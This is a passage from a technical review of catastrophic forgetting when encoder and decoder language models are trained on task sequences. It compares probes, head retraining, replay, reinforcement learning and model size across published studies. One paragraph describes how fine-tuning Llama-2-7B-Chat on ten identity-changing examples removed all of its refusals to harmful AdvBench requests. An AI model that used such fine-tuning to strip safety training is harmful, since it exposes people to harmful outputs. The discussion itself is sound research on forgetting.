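| GPT-2 base, CLINC150 | 1.31 | 83.71 | 85.28 |
| GPT-2 large, CLINC150 | 6.48 | 91.95 | 93.89 |
| BERT-base, OntoNotes5 | 4.38 | 52.89 | 71.93 |
| BERT-base, I2B2 | 5.26 | 58.18 | 73.40 |

(Zheng and colleagues' appendix gives 12.26 instead of 9.26 for Pythia on CLINC150, a difference too small to matter here.)

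In every row, the model's own accuracy on old tasks has collapsed, but the probe does at least as well as it did before training on the task sequence. So the finding that the backbone remains usable when the output fails transfers from encoders to decoders.

CLINC150 is a poor test of memory, however, because Pythia's pretrained features already separated the requests almost as well as they ever would. FewRel is a better test. Sequential training on it raised probe accuracy by 25 points, and the improvement was still present at the end. Some of that gain may have come from the model adapting to finding relations in general, which later tasks would keep reinforcing. The best other method, which replays examples generated by the model itself, ended at 81.54%, so plain sequential fine-tuning left the backbone about four points worse than it could have been.

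BERT also lost a little knowledge. On the two name-finding datasets, methods that protect old knowledge gave probe scores one to three points higher than sequential fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues claim that the backbone hardly forgets, but they attribute this difference to the forgetting that does occur there.

### SEQ*

If the classifier is what fails, protecting it should recover much of the accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested this with SEQ*, a modified form of sequential fine-tuning:

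1. Fine-tune the whole model on the first task only, for one pass through the data with encoders and three with decoders. This "warm-up" adapts the features to the kind of text and task.
2. Freeze the backbone for the rest of the sequence.
3. Add a new set of classifier weights for each task, train them, and freeze them before the next task begins. New tasks then can't move the vectors for old classes.
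4. If there are no stored examples of old tasks, score each class by the cosine between its weight vector and the features. An ordinary linear classifier multiplies this cosine by the lengths of both vectors, so a new class with a long weight vector could win too often.
5. Optionally, create the weights for all future classes at the start and train them along with the first task. They have no examples yet, so training only lowers their scores on the first task's texts. This step requires knowing how many classes will come.

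On CLINC150, Pythia-410M reached 75.96% with the first four steps and 84.51% with the fifth. Each new task trained only 10,240 weights, one vector of 1,024 numbers for each of its ten classes.

Zheng and colleagues also applied the steps separately, so we can compare Pythia with BERT. All the Pythia results in this table use cosine scores and no stored examples. The BERT results use an ordinary linear classifier and allow one stored example per class, so the columns are better for comparing patterns than exact scores.

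| Variant, CLINC150 accuracy in percent | Pythia-410M | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 5.97 | 11.09 |
| Freeze only the backbone | 6.08 | 25.26 |
| Freeze only the old classifiers | 64.28 | 78.08 |
| Freeze both, without warm-up | 62.72 | 44.97 |
| SEQ* | 75.96 | 69.30 |
| SEQ* with weights for future classes | 84.51 | 68.50 |

Freezing the old classifiers gave by far the largest single improvement for both models. Freezing only the backbone did almost nothing for Pythia and helped BERT modestly. These results are stronger evidence than the probes because they show how freezing one part of the model affects its actual accuracy.

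The best full recipe transfers less well. BERT did better when its backbone kept learning, and preparing weights for future classes helped Pythia but not BERT. SEQ* also failed on the small GPT-2, reaching 4.55% accuracy without the optional step and 10.17% with it, even though a probe on the same backbone reached nearly 87%. The classifier with cosine scores was hard to train on that model. On the large GPT-2, the corresponding figures for SEQ* were 72.95% and 87.93%, so it does not fail on every decoder.

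SEQ* works less well when the backbone has more to learn. On FewRel, Pythia reached only 46.12%, or 61.99% with the optional step. Since the backbone stops learning after the first task, a good SEQ* score mainly shows that pretraining and one task provide adequate features for the others, not that a backbone can keep learning without forgetting.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

A high probe score shows that a new classifier can separate the classes using the frozen features. But the probe is trained on labelled examples from the old tasks, often all of them at once, and continual learning usually assumes that these are no longer available. The score therefore estimates how much accuracy someone could recover with the old data, while the model's users still get the collapsed accuracy.

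A high probe score doesn't show where the useful features came from. On CLINC150, they came largely from pretraining, and even models that started with random weights scored well after the sequence. Testing memory therefore requires probing the model before it learns a task, just after, and at the end of the sequence. The increase from the first probe to the second shows what the model learned, and the change from the second to the third shows how much of that it lost.

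Probes can also hide changes. If later training rotates the features of an old task, a new probe learns their rotated positions and its accuracy stays the same. That accuracy is a reasonable test of whether the information still exists, but it is misleading as evidence that the backbone hasn't changed.

A low probe score is also ambiguous, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The prototype probes did worse than linear probes on the same features, so one could easily mistake a probe's weakness for forgetting.

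### Measuring encoders and decoders at three points

Kim and colleagues addressed some of these problems by measuring forgetting with the model's own trained head, with a new probe, and by how well the backbone's features separate the classes without any classifier. Their main comparison covered four versions of BERT and RoBERTa and six small decoders from the Pythia and Qwen families. In this comparison, the decoders wrote the class name as text, so their trained head was the vocabulary head.

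One of their separability measures groups the feature vectors into as many clusters as there are classes without using labels, then matches clusters to classes to maximize accuracy. On CLINC150, RoBERTa-base with replay scored 67% through its own head and 80% by clustering. Pythia-410M, trained with a method that generates its own replay examples, scored 34% through its head and 71% by clustering. Both backbones had kept the classes further apart than their heads' accuracy suggested. On TACRED, another relation dataset, Pythia scored about 29% either way, so clustering the features isn't always more accurate than using the head.

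After sequential fine-tuning, backward transfer averaged −86.7 at the decoders' trained heads but was close to zero with new probes for most models and methods. Separability fell by an intermediate amount. The encoders showed the same pattern, with severe forgetting at the head, almost none with a probe and a moderate change in separability. For both types of model, the amount of forgetting depends heavily on where researchers measure it.

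Kim and colleagues also found that backbones which kept old classes well separated tended to improve less on new ones. The correlation was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and score, averaging −0.74, and was generally stronger in decoders. Some negative correlation is built into the calculation, because one quantity subtracts the score just after learning a task and the other adds it. But the correlations at the trained head and with probes were weaker and not consistently negative, so the calculation alone doesn't explain the pattern.

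Kim and colleagues' extra runs with Qwen3-0.6B on CLINC150 illustrate the trade-off. They assigned each text to the class with the nearest average vector. Under sequential fine-tuning, accuracy by this measure rose by five points when the model learned a task and later fell by three. With the replay method DER++, it rose by 44 points and later fell by 35. A method meant to reduce forgetting can therefore alter a decoder's backbone far more than plain fine-tuning does.

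### Retraining only the vocabulary head

A probe on a decoder replaces the part that writes text, so it can't show whether the decoder could still produce its old answers. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the vocabulary head and retrained it, with the backbone frozen. Before testing each task, they trained the head on that task's training data for up to three passes. They restored the original head afterwards. They then compared the improvement with the whole distance to joint training:

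$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{standard}}}$$

Here *A* is the final average accuracy. The table gives averages for Pythia-410M, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B over five task sequences. Joint training reached 96.38%. L2KD, LAMOL_KD and PCLL combine replay of generated examples with distillation, which trains a model to match another model's outputs.

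| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy with retrained head | Recovery | Backward transfer | Backward transfer with retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.07 | 74.73 | 74.6% | −87.79 | −19.12 |
| L2KD | 40.72 | 95.56 | 98.5% | −42.75 | −1.76 |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63 | 94.14 | 96.0% | −62.39 | −2.68 |
| PCLL | 41.63 | 94.51 | 96.6% | −61.48 | −1.89 |

Retraining the head nearly closed the gap to joint training after replay and distillation, but left about a quarter of it after plain sequential fine-tuning. Retraining the head is therefore a more demanding test than a new probe, and it distinguishes between methods that look alike with probes alone.

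These figures are still overly optimistic because the head was retrained separately for each task, so it was never tested on telling the answers to different tasks apart. The probes of Tao and colleagues have a similar limitation. Kim and colleagues also tried a more practical version on Llama-3.2-1B, retraining one head for all the tasks so far with roughly one stored example per class. In four tests, average accuracy rose from 35.9% to 59.7%, a large improvement from very little data but far from complete recovery.

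Those four tests came from a separate set of training runs, in which sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150 left Llama at 47.6%. In the main runs, the same model, dataset and method gave 5.9%. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference. Results vary so much within this one study that it would be unwise to rely on the exact amount of forgetting measured for any one type of model.

### The disagreement over FewRel

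The unrecovered quarter is spread unevenly across task sequences. After sequential fine-tuning of Pythia-410M, a retrained head came within 0.1 points of joint training on TACRED but fell 21 to 24 points short on three other sequences. On FewRel it fell 44 points short, at 51.31% against 95.35%, and the other two decoders had nearly the same shortfall. Kim and colleagues interpret this as damage to the backbone. Yet Zheng and colleagues' probe scored 77.39% on FewRel with the same model after sequential fine-tuning, even though it had to choose among all 80 relations, which is harder.

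The two tests differ because a probe only has to pick a class, while the decoder must write the whole label exactly. Kim and colleagues retrained the head only on the first token of each label, so a model that starts an old label correctly but no longer finishes it would fail their test, even if its features separate the relations well.

Their other results make this explanation plausible. Their averages imply that, just before Pythia first trained on each task, it scored about 5% on FewRel with a retrained head, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten relations, and about 4% on CLINC150. Zheng and colleagues' probes on the pretrained model scored 52% and 91% on these datasets. Retraining the head can evidently fail even when the features are good, if the model hasn't been trained to write the labels. Replay continues that training, which would explain why L2KD's shortfall on FewRel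 was at most 0.3 points.

The same calculation gives about 88% for TACRED. The retrained head could do most of that task before the backbone had trained on it, so the nearly perfect recovery is weak evidence that the backbone retained what it learned.

Separability on FewRel also suggests that the model's features weren't severely damaged. In Kim and colleagues' extra runs with Llama-3.2-1B, backward transfer on FewRel was −68.4 at the trained head but only −2.9 when they assigned texts to the nearest class average. I therefore think most of the 44 points come from losing the ability to write the old labels, and a smaller part from losing the features that distinguish the relations. Retraining the head on complete FewRel labels would test this directly. The more practical version of head retraining uses complete labels, but Kim and colleagues didn't run it on FewRel.

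If this reading is right, a generative model can forget how to continue an answer after the first token, and an ordinary probe can't detect that loss. A BERT classifier never had to learn this because it picks a class in one step, so a new classifier can restore everything BERT's output layer did.

### Larger generative models

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned larger decoders sequentially, up to 8 billion parameters. In each of the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, the largest model tested kept old classes better separated than the smallest, but size made little difference to how much separability improved when a model learned a new task. They lacked the computing power to train models of 32 or 70 billion parameters, so the evidence from features doesn't cover the largest models.

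For larger models, some researchers have used how quickly behaviour changes to judge whether knowledge remains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Qiu, Ma and Xidi Cai studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter decoder trained to refuse harmful requests. At first it refused every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. After it was trained for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new identity, it refused none.

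Zheng and colleagues consider it implausible that ten examples could erase the effect of about 100,000 safety examples. They argue that the model may have kept what it learned but stopped applying it. They make the same argument about ordinary tasks, such as answering science questions after training on 5,000 examples. They studied these with TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes mathematics and code completion.

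The speed of a collapse alone is weak evidence that the knowledge survives, because a small change to the weights could in principle do a lot of damage. A better test is whether a few examples of the old task bring the behaviour back. The examples used to repair Llama were ten harmful instructions, with refusals generated by the original model. But this kind of test needs a baseline, just as a probe does. If a model without safety training also learned to refuse from the same ten examples, a quick recovery wouldn't prove that the earlier training had survived.

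## What changes when the tasks require generated text?

A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a model that writes its answer makes one per token, and a single wrong token can make the whole answer wrong. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* tokens are right with probability *p*ⁿ. If forgetting lowers accuracy per token from 99% to 95%, the share of 20-token answers that are entirely right therefore falls from 82% to 36%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and a good summary needn't match a reference word for word. But it shows why forgetting scores for one-word answers and long answers aren't comparable when only exact matches count.

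Unlike a BERT classifier's output, a generated answer can also contain the right information and still score zero. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that models specialised in programming sometimes assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed the variable, when the scoring software required a letter.

Vertical forgetting, the loss of abilities outside the task sequence, is also easier to notice in generative models. Luo and colleagues needed probes to detect it in BERT, but chatbot users would notice if the model could no longer do arithmetic.

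### An encoder and a decoder trained on the same code

Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared the two model types on generating program code. They used an encoder built like RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, and a decoder built like GPT-2, with 110 million. They pretrained both from scratch on the same set of about nine million Java methods (short blocks of code) from GitHub. Before pretraining, they removed every method that used certain APIs, the functions a software library offers to other programs, so these APIs were new to both models.

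They then fine-tuned each model on five groups of these APIs in turn: general Java utilities, security, Android, web programming and Google's Guava library. Each group had between 13,000 and 47,000 training examples. In one task, the model read the code before an API call and predicted the single token that names the function, such as "min". In the other, it wrote the whole API usage, including the parameters and punctuation.

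The table shows how many points of exact-match accuracy each model lost between learning a domain and the end of the sequence, when trained without any method to reduce forgetting. Guava was the last domain, so no later training could reduce accuracy on it.

| Domain | Single-token calls: decoder | Single-token calls: encoder | Whole usages: decoder | Whole usages: encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
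| General | 5.64 | 10.99 | 13.00 | 11.80 |
| Security | 6.71 | 23.38 | 13.55 | 22.74 |
| Android | 6.77 | 11.15 | 10.68 | 11.91 |
| Web | 1.80 | 10.99 | 5.09 | 7.23 |

On single-token calls, the encoder lost 14.1 points on average and the decoder 5.2, though the two had started from similar scores. On the security domain, for example, the encoder scored 58% and the decoder 61% just after learning it. After learning one more domain, the encoder fell to 33% and the decoder to 58%.

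The gap narrowed on whole usages, where the encoder lost 13.4 points and the decoder 10.6. On the general domain, the decoder lost slightly more. The decoder's forgetting doubled with the longer answers, as we would expect if errors compound, while the encoder's hardly changed. But the encoder was much worse at writing whole usages, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its accuracy on the general domain averaged 21% over the training sequence, compared with 37% for the decoder. Relative to those averages, the encoder still lost more.

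Weyssow and colleagues give a likely reason for the encoder's forgetting. The decoder kept its pretrained vocabulary head, but they gave the encoder a new language-model head with random weights, which they expected to make it less stable. They took the results as confirmation but didn't test the explanation separately. They could have done so by giving the decoder a random head too, or by keeping the encoder's pretrained head for filling in masked words.

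The encoder's head had already trained on the general domain before any forgetting could occur. However, the output vectors for function names that appear only in later domains were probably still untrained when training on those domains began, much like those for new classes in a BERT classifier.

The tasks also suited the decoder because both models received only the code before the gap. The decoder was pretrained this way, whereas the encoder had learned to use code on both sides. The encoder may also have had less pretraining, since it trained for about two days and the decoder for about seven on the same kind of hardware.

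Wu and colleagues put new classifiers on both BERT and GPT-2 and found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Both studies are consistent with the view that forgetting depends more on how closely the task and output head match a model's pretraining than on whether it is an encoder or a decoder.

### Remedies for forgetting in code models

Weyssow and colleagues tried five remedies on both models. EWC, synaptic intelligence (SI) and Riemannian walk (RWalk) penalize changes to important weights, but each estimates importance differently. Replay kept 200 old examples, and cumulative training kept all the old examples.

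The table gives results for whole usages. Forgetting is the average loss in points over four domains, and negative numbers mean improvement. The score is the exact-match accuracy on each domain, averaged over the training stages starting when the model learned that domain, then over all five domains.

| Method | Decoder: forgetting | Decoder: score | Encoder: forgetting | Encoder: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
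| Sequential fine-tuning | 10.6 | 40.2 | 13.4 | 23.4 |
| EWC | 10.6 | 40.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| SI | 5.0 | 40.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| RWalk | 3.8 | 39.7 | 8.2 | 24.6 |
| Replay, 200 examples | 8.3 | 40.6 | 11.3 | 24.5 |
| Cumulative training | −4.5 | 37.2 | −2.7 | 26.3 |

EWC barely helped either model, as in most of the classification experiments. But SI and RWalk reduced forgetting more than replay did, so the encoder finding that weight regularisation helps little may be partly specific to EWC. Replay's memory was also small for this task. By the time the models learned Guava, 200 stored examples had to represent about 119,000, and they can't have included many of the usages that the models had to reproduce exactly. On single-token calls, replay generally gave the best or second-best average accuracy.

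On both tasks, the penalty that reduced forgetting most was RWalk in the decoder and SI in the encoder. Testing only the encoder would therefore have led to choosing SI, which worked well in the decoder but not as well as RWalk.

Forgetting less didn't make the decoder much better overall. All the methods except cumulative training had nearly the same average score, because the penalties protected old domains partly by limiting what the model learned about new ones. On Guava, for example, the decoder reached 44.9% with sequential fine-tuning and 41.2% with RWalk. Cumulative training reached 31.4%, and Weyssow and colleagues suggest that the growing amount of old data made it harder for the models to learn from new data.

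### The loss of general abilities in TRACE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *TRACE*, a test of continual instruction tuning that also measures abilities outside the task sequence. Its eight tasks, each with 5,000 training examples, include classifying the stance of Chinese social media posts, summarising council meetings, simplifying German news, completing Python code and answering science and arithmetic questions. They fine-tuned two versions each of Llama 2 and Vicuna and one of Baichuan 2, all chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

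Updating all the weights with no remedy for forgetting gave backward transfer of −5.9 to −15.4 points. These figures are averaged over eight tasks instead of the usual seven, which would make the losses about a seventh larger. The losses are mild compared with BERT's collapse under a single classifier, probably because the prompts identify the task, as in Haque's experiments. Replaying 10% of the earlier data, together with some general instruction examples, made backward transfer slightly positive for every model.

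Results differed for abilities that the task sequence did not cover. The table shows these scores for the two Llama 2 chat models before training, after sequential fine-tuning, and after training with replay.

| Benchmark | 7B: before | 7B: after | 7B: replay | 13B: before | 13B: after | 13B: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 43.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
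| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 49.7 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |

(The abstract gives the larger model's starting maths score as 28.8 instead of 43.1, but on either figure the ability was almost gone afterwards.)

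Replay prevented the forgetting of the trained tasks but did not help with maths, so measuring only backward transfer would have made it look as if replay had solved the problem. Some other abilities improved, including question answering in languages other than English.

The maths result probably doesn't mean the models forgot arithmetic. GSM8K problems take several steps, and models do better on them when they write out their working. TRACE's two arithmetic tasks have bare numbers as answers, so training on them may teach a model to skip the working. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they tracked BBH scores through the sequence. The scores rose after the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks.

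They then had GPT-4 write explanations for the training answers and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama on those, using only 500 examples per task. The model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than it did after ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The small number of examples may also have helped, but the result suggests that part of the loss came from how the model had learned to answer.

Scoring rules also make these results harder to interpret. *SAE-FD* (2026), which tests another method on TRACE, describes the official protocol. Most of the classification and arithmetic answers must match the reference exactly. For the science questions, only the first character of the answer counts, so a response that begins with "The answer is B" would be marked wrong even if B is correct. Code gets partial credit for similarity to the reference. TRACE's average therefore combines tasks that differ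 in how much a change of wording can lower the score.

TRACE also complicates the encoder finding that training only a few parameters reduces forgetting. Wang and colleagues tested LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. They trained the same matrices on every task, a setup similar to the ordinary adapter that Ke and colleagues found inadequate in BERT. On the smaller Llama, backward transfer was −45.7 with LoRA and −8.3 with full fine-tuning, and LoRA was also much worse on three of the other four models. But LoRA preserved more of the maths ability than full fine-tuning did, leaving the smaller Llama at 14.7% on GSM8K.

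### Forgetting in released models

Developers routinely train language models in stages, and their models don't usually lose the ability to do maths. Harmon and colleagues therefore measured how much these stages make models forget in practice. They compared nearly 30 released models with the earlier versions developers had built them from, using close to 100 sets of questions on subjects from logic to law.

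They counted individual questions, because an average can hide changes in both directions. If a model newly fails 10% of the questions and newly solves another 8%, its accuracy falls by only two points. They also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Let *F* be the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, *a* its accuracy, and *k* the number of options. Then

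$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

The fraction is an estimate of how many of the original answers were lucky guesses. Multiplying it by the later error rate gives the forgetting expected from luck alone. With four options and accuracy falling from 80% to 78%, luck accounts for about 1.5 of the 10 points of measured forgetting, leaving 8.5.

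The table shows selected results as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing. "Known before" is the most the model could have forgotten.

| Kind of training | Resulting model | Forgotten | Gained | Known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
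| Reasoning, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen, 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 | 72.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning about code | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Maths | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

In the first five rows, the models forgot between 6% and 11% of the questions and in most cases gained more than they lost. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than continual-learning experiments suggest. But the losses were uneven. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 had forgotten about 25% of the questions in the "culture" category, which covers sports and film recommendations.

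The last two rows look more like the continual-learning experiments. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its predecessor's knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on one or two subjects generally forgot more than models trained on a mixture, which suggests that breadth of data explains much of the difference between released models and TRACE. Training on a broad mixture repeatedly revisits old material, so it works somewhat like replay. Developers can also discard bad versions, so training probably goes wrong more often than the released models show.

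Measured forgetting also depends on how the model is prompted and how its answers are scored. When Harmon and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5 Coder in a chat format without examples, it often embedded its answers in code and so seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Adding a few examples of the expected format removed much of the apparent loss. In other comparisons, they used a language model to find answers that the scoring software had missed, which made the worst results less severe but left the overall trends unchanged. They caution that their measure can still count knowledge as forgotten when the model merely fails to express it.

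### Reinforcement learning

All the BERT experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to give the answers in a training set. Generative models can also be trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two recent studies found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

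Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, a paper accepted at the ICML conference in 2026, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of questions about images in turn. This model combines an image encoder with a decoder-only language model. Their main reinforcement method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, eight in this experiment, and gives answer *i* the weight

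$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and the other terms are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers that of answers with negative ones.

| Training | Final average on the seven tasks | Forgetting | MMMU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 54.0 | −10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
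| Supervised, all tasks at once | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 60.0 | −2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |

GRPO came within three points of joint supervised training on the seven tasks. It also slightly improved the model's scores on MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two difficult tests of general knowledge and reasoning, while supervised training lowered them sharply. Most of the drop on MMLU-Pro also occurred when the model learned all the tasks at once, so it came mainly from supervised training on these data rather than from learning the tasks in sequence.

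GRPO learned some tasks less well, though. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, it finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for supervised training. Its advantage in geometry seems to have come largely from reasoning before answering. It scored 38.4%, compared with 20.2% for supervised training, but only 23.8% when Lai and colleagues trained it to answer directly. The direct-answer version still had a final average of 59.4% over the seven tasks, so written reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference between GRPO and supervised training.

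The result also held on text-only tasks. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Depending on which dataset came first, forgetting was 10.4 or 8.7 points with supervised training and 1.8 or 1.2 points with GRPO.

These comparisons used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised training, which is a weakness because a high rate can cause forgetting by itself. Equal rates wouldn't have been fair either, since the right rate differs between methods. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with this by training dozens of models with different settings for each method and comparing the best trade-offs between learning a new task and retaining old abilities.

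Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised training improved it only with substantial losses on them, most of all when the new task was maths.

### Why training on a model's own answers may forget less

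Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this distance with KL divergence. For an original model π₀ and a trained model π, one version is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*.

Suppose a model gives a correct short answer 30% of the time, a correct long answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally would ideally move it to 75% short and 25% long, keeping their 3:1 ratio. Supervised training on only the long answer would move it towards 100% long. Both outcomes are always correct, but the divergence from the original model is 0.92 with reinforcement learning and 2.30 with supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under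 certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

This preference can only arise when a task has several correct answers. A BERT classifier normally has only one correct label per text, which helps explain why the encoder literature has no equivalent. The effect also occurs outside decoders. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced it in a small image network that they had pretrained on images of digits and clothing. They fine-tuned the network on the digits, accepting any digit of the same parity as a correct answer, and then measured what it had forgotten about clothing.

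In that network, divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an *R*² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of weight change predicted it less well, with values from 0.34 to 0.58. One of the best of these measures weights each change by its estimated importance, much as EWC does, and its weaker fit may be one reason EWC often disappoints. In language models, the *R*² for divergence was lower, at 0.71.

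The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from a supervised experiment on the digit network. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, then trained it on those labels. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

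The proof uses the divergence defined above, but the best predictor in the experiments was KL(π₀‖π), which swaps the two models. The version in the proof did almost as well, with an *R*² of 0.93. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a larger divergence on a new task should damage old abilities.

Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation. When all eight sampled answers get the same reward, every weight *A*ᵢ is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. Supervised training still pushes the model towards the given answer, even when the model already gives that answer or cannot learn it. Lai and colleagues call this explanation empirical and leave direct measurements of interference between tasks to future work.

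Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised training because the model also learns from wrong answers, a view they attribute to Lai and colleagues. A simple method that trained only on correct answers sampled from the model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that trained on both correct and incorrect answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. The simple method's result is still compatible with the idea of selective updates. If every answer the model samples is correct, the updates cancel out on average, because training reinforces each answer only as often as the model already produces it.

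Released models don't show this advantage clearly. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained with supervised learning and those trained with reinforcement learning. The models also differ in starting point, subject and amount of data, which could easily hide an effect. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the training method can matter, but Harmon's comparison suggests that the choice of data often matters more.

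### Do larger models forget more?

Mehta and colleagues found that larger encoders usually forgot less. Results for decoders conflict, sometimes within one study. In the table, higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, trained tasks (Llama 2 chat, 7B and 13B) | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| TRACE, general abilities (same models) | 2.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised training on three image tasks (Qwen-VL, 3B and 8B) | 4.4 | 7.1 |
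| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5, 3B and 32B) | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B and 32B) | 13.0 | 8.4 |

In TRACE, the larger Llama retained the trained tasks slightly better than the smaller one but lost five times as much general ability. The two Vicuna models showed the same pattern. The larger models lost more partly because they started with more general ability, as in Haque's experiments. Their higher starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama finished well below the smaller one in reasoning (19.5% against 30.1%) and also scored lower in factual knowledge.

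Dividing the knowledge lost by what a model knew beforehand makes the comparison fairer when starting levels differ. By that measure, the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost about 17% of its knowledge during instruction tuning and the largest lost about 9%. Forgetting also fell with size among the s1.1 models, which had light training on reasoning examples, from 12% at 7 billion parameters to 5% at 32 billion.

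The studies also train on different kinds of data. TRACE uses eight fairly narrow tasks with mostly short answers, while developers usually tune released models on broad mixtures. Larger models may retain more of their abilities under broad training, but adapt more completely to narrow data and lose other abilities as a result. No study here tested this by training several sizes of one model on both kinds of data. Lai and colleagues' comparison of image models is little help because the smaller model comes from Qwen2.5 and the larger from the newer Qwen3.

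Harmon and colleagues cite two earlier studies that cover different ranges of model size. In one, pretrained models of up to about 100 million parameters became more resistant to forgetting as they grew. In the other, the source of the BLOOMZ and mT0 comparison, forgetting increased as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues' own results extend to 32 billion parameters and mostly show less forgetting in larger models, but not for every subject. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 lost 6.8% after instruction tuning at 3 billion parameters, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion.

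## Do encoder-decoder models behave like encoders or like decoders?

Encoder-decoder models don't consistently behave like either encoder-only or decoder-only models. With a classifier on top, BART forgets as completely as BERT does, but it forgets less when it generates the label as text. Comparisons with decoder-only models have conflicting results about which type forgets more, and each also varies something other than architecture. Nearly all of this evidence comes from BART, T5 and models derived from T5.

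### One BART with two kinds of output

The cleanest experiment, in *Class-Incremental Learning based on Label Generation* (Shao, Guo and colleagues, 2023), changes only the output. It trained the base version of BART, with 139 million parameters, on five sequences of classification tasks. In one version, a linear classifier chose among the classes. In the other, BART wrote the name of the class, such as "change language", and a separate small model picked the class so far whose name was closest in meaning to the written text. Neither version received the task identity or had any protection against forgetting.

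The table gives final accuracy in percent. The second column is the score a model would get if it got only the last task right, assuming tasks of equal size. Banking77 consists of requests from bank customers.

| Dataset | Last task only | Classifier | Label generation | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 37.6 | 94.7 |
| Banking77 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 26.9 | 88.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10.0 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 86.8 |
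| FewRel | 12.5 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 85.1 |
| TACRED | 12.5 | 11.0 | 23.4 | 70.4 |

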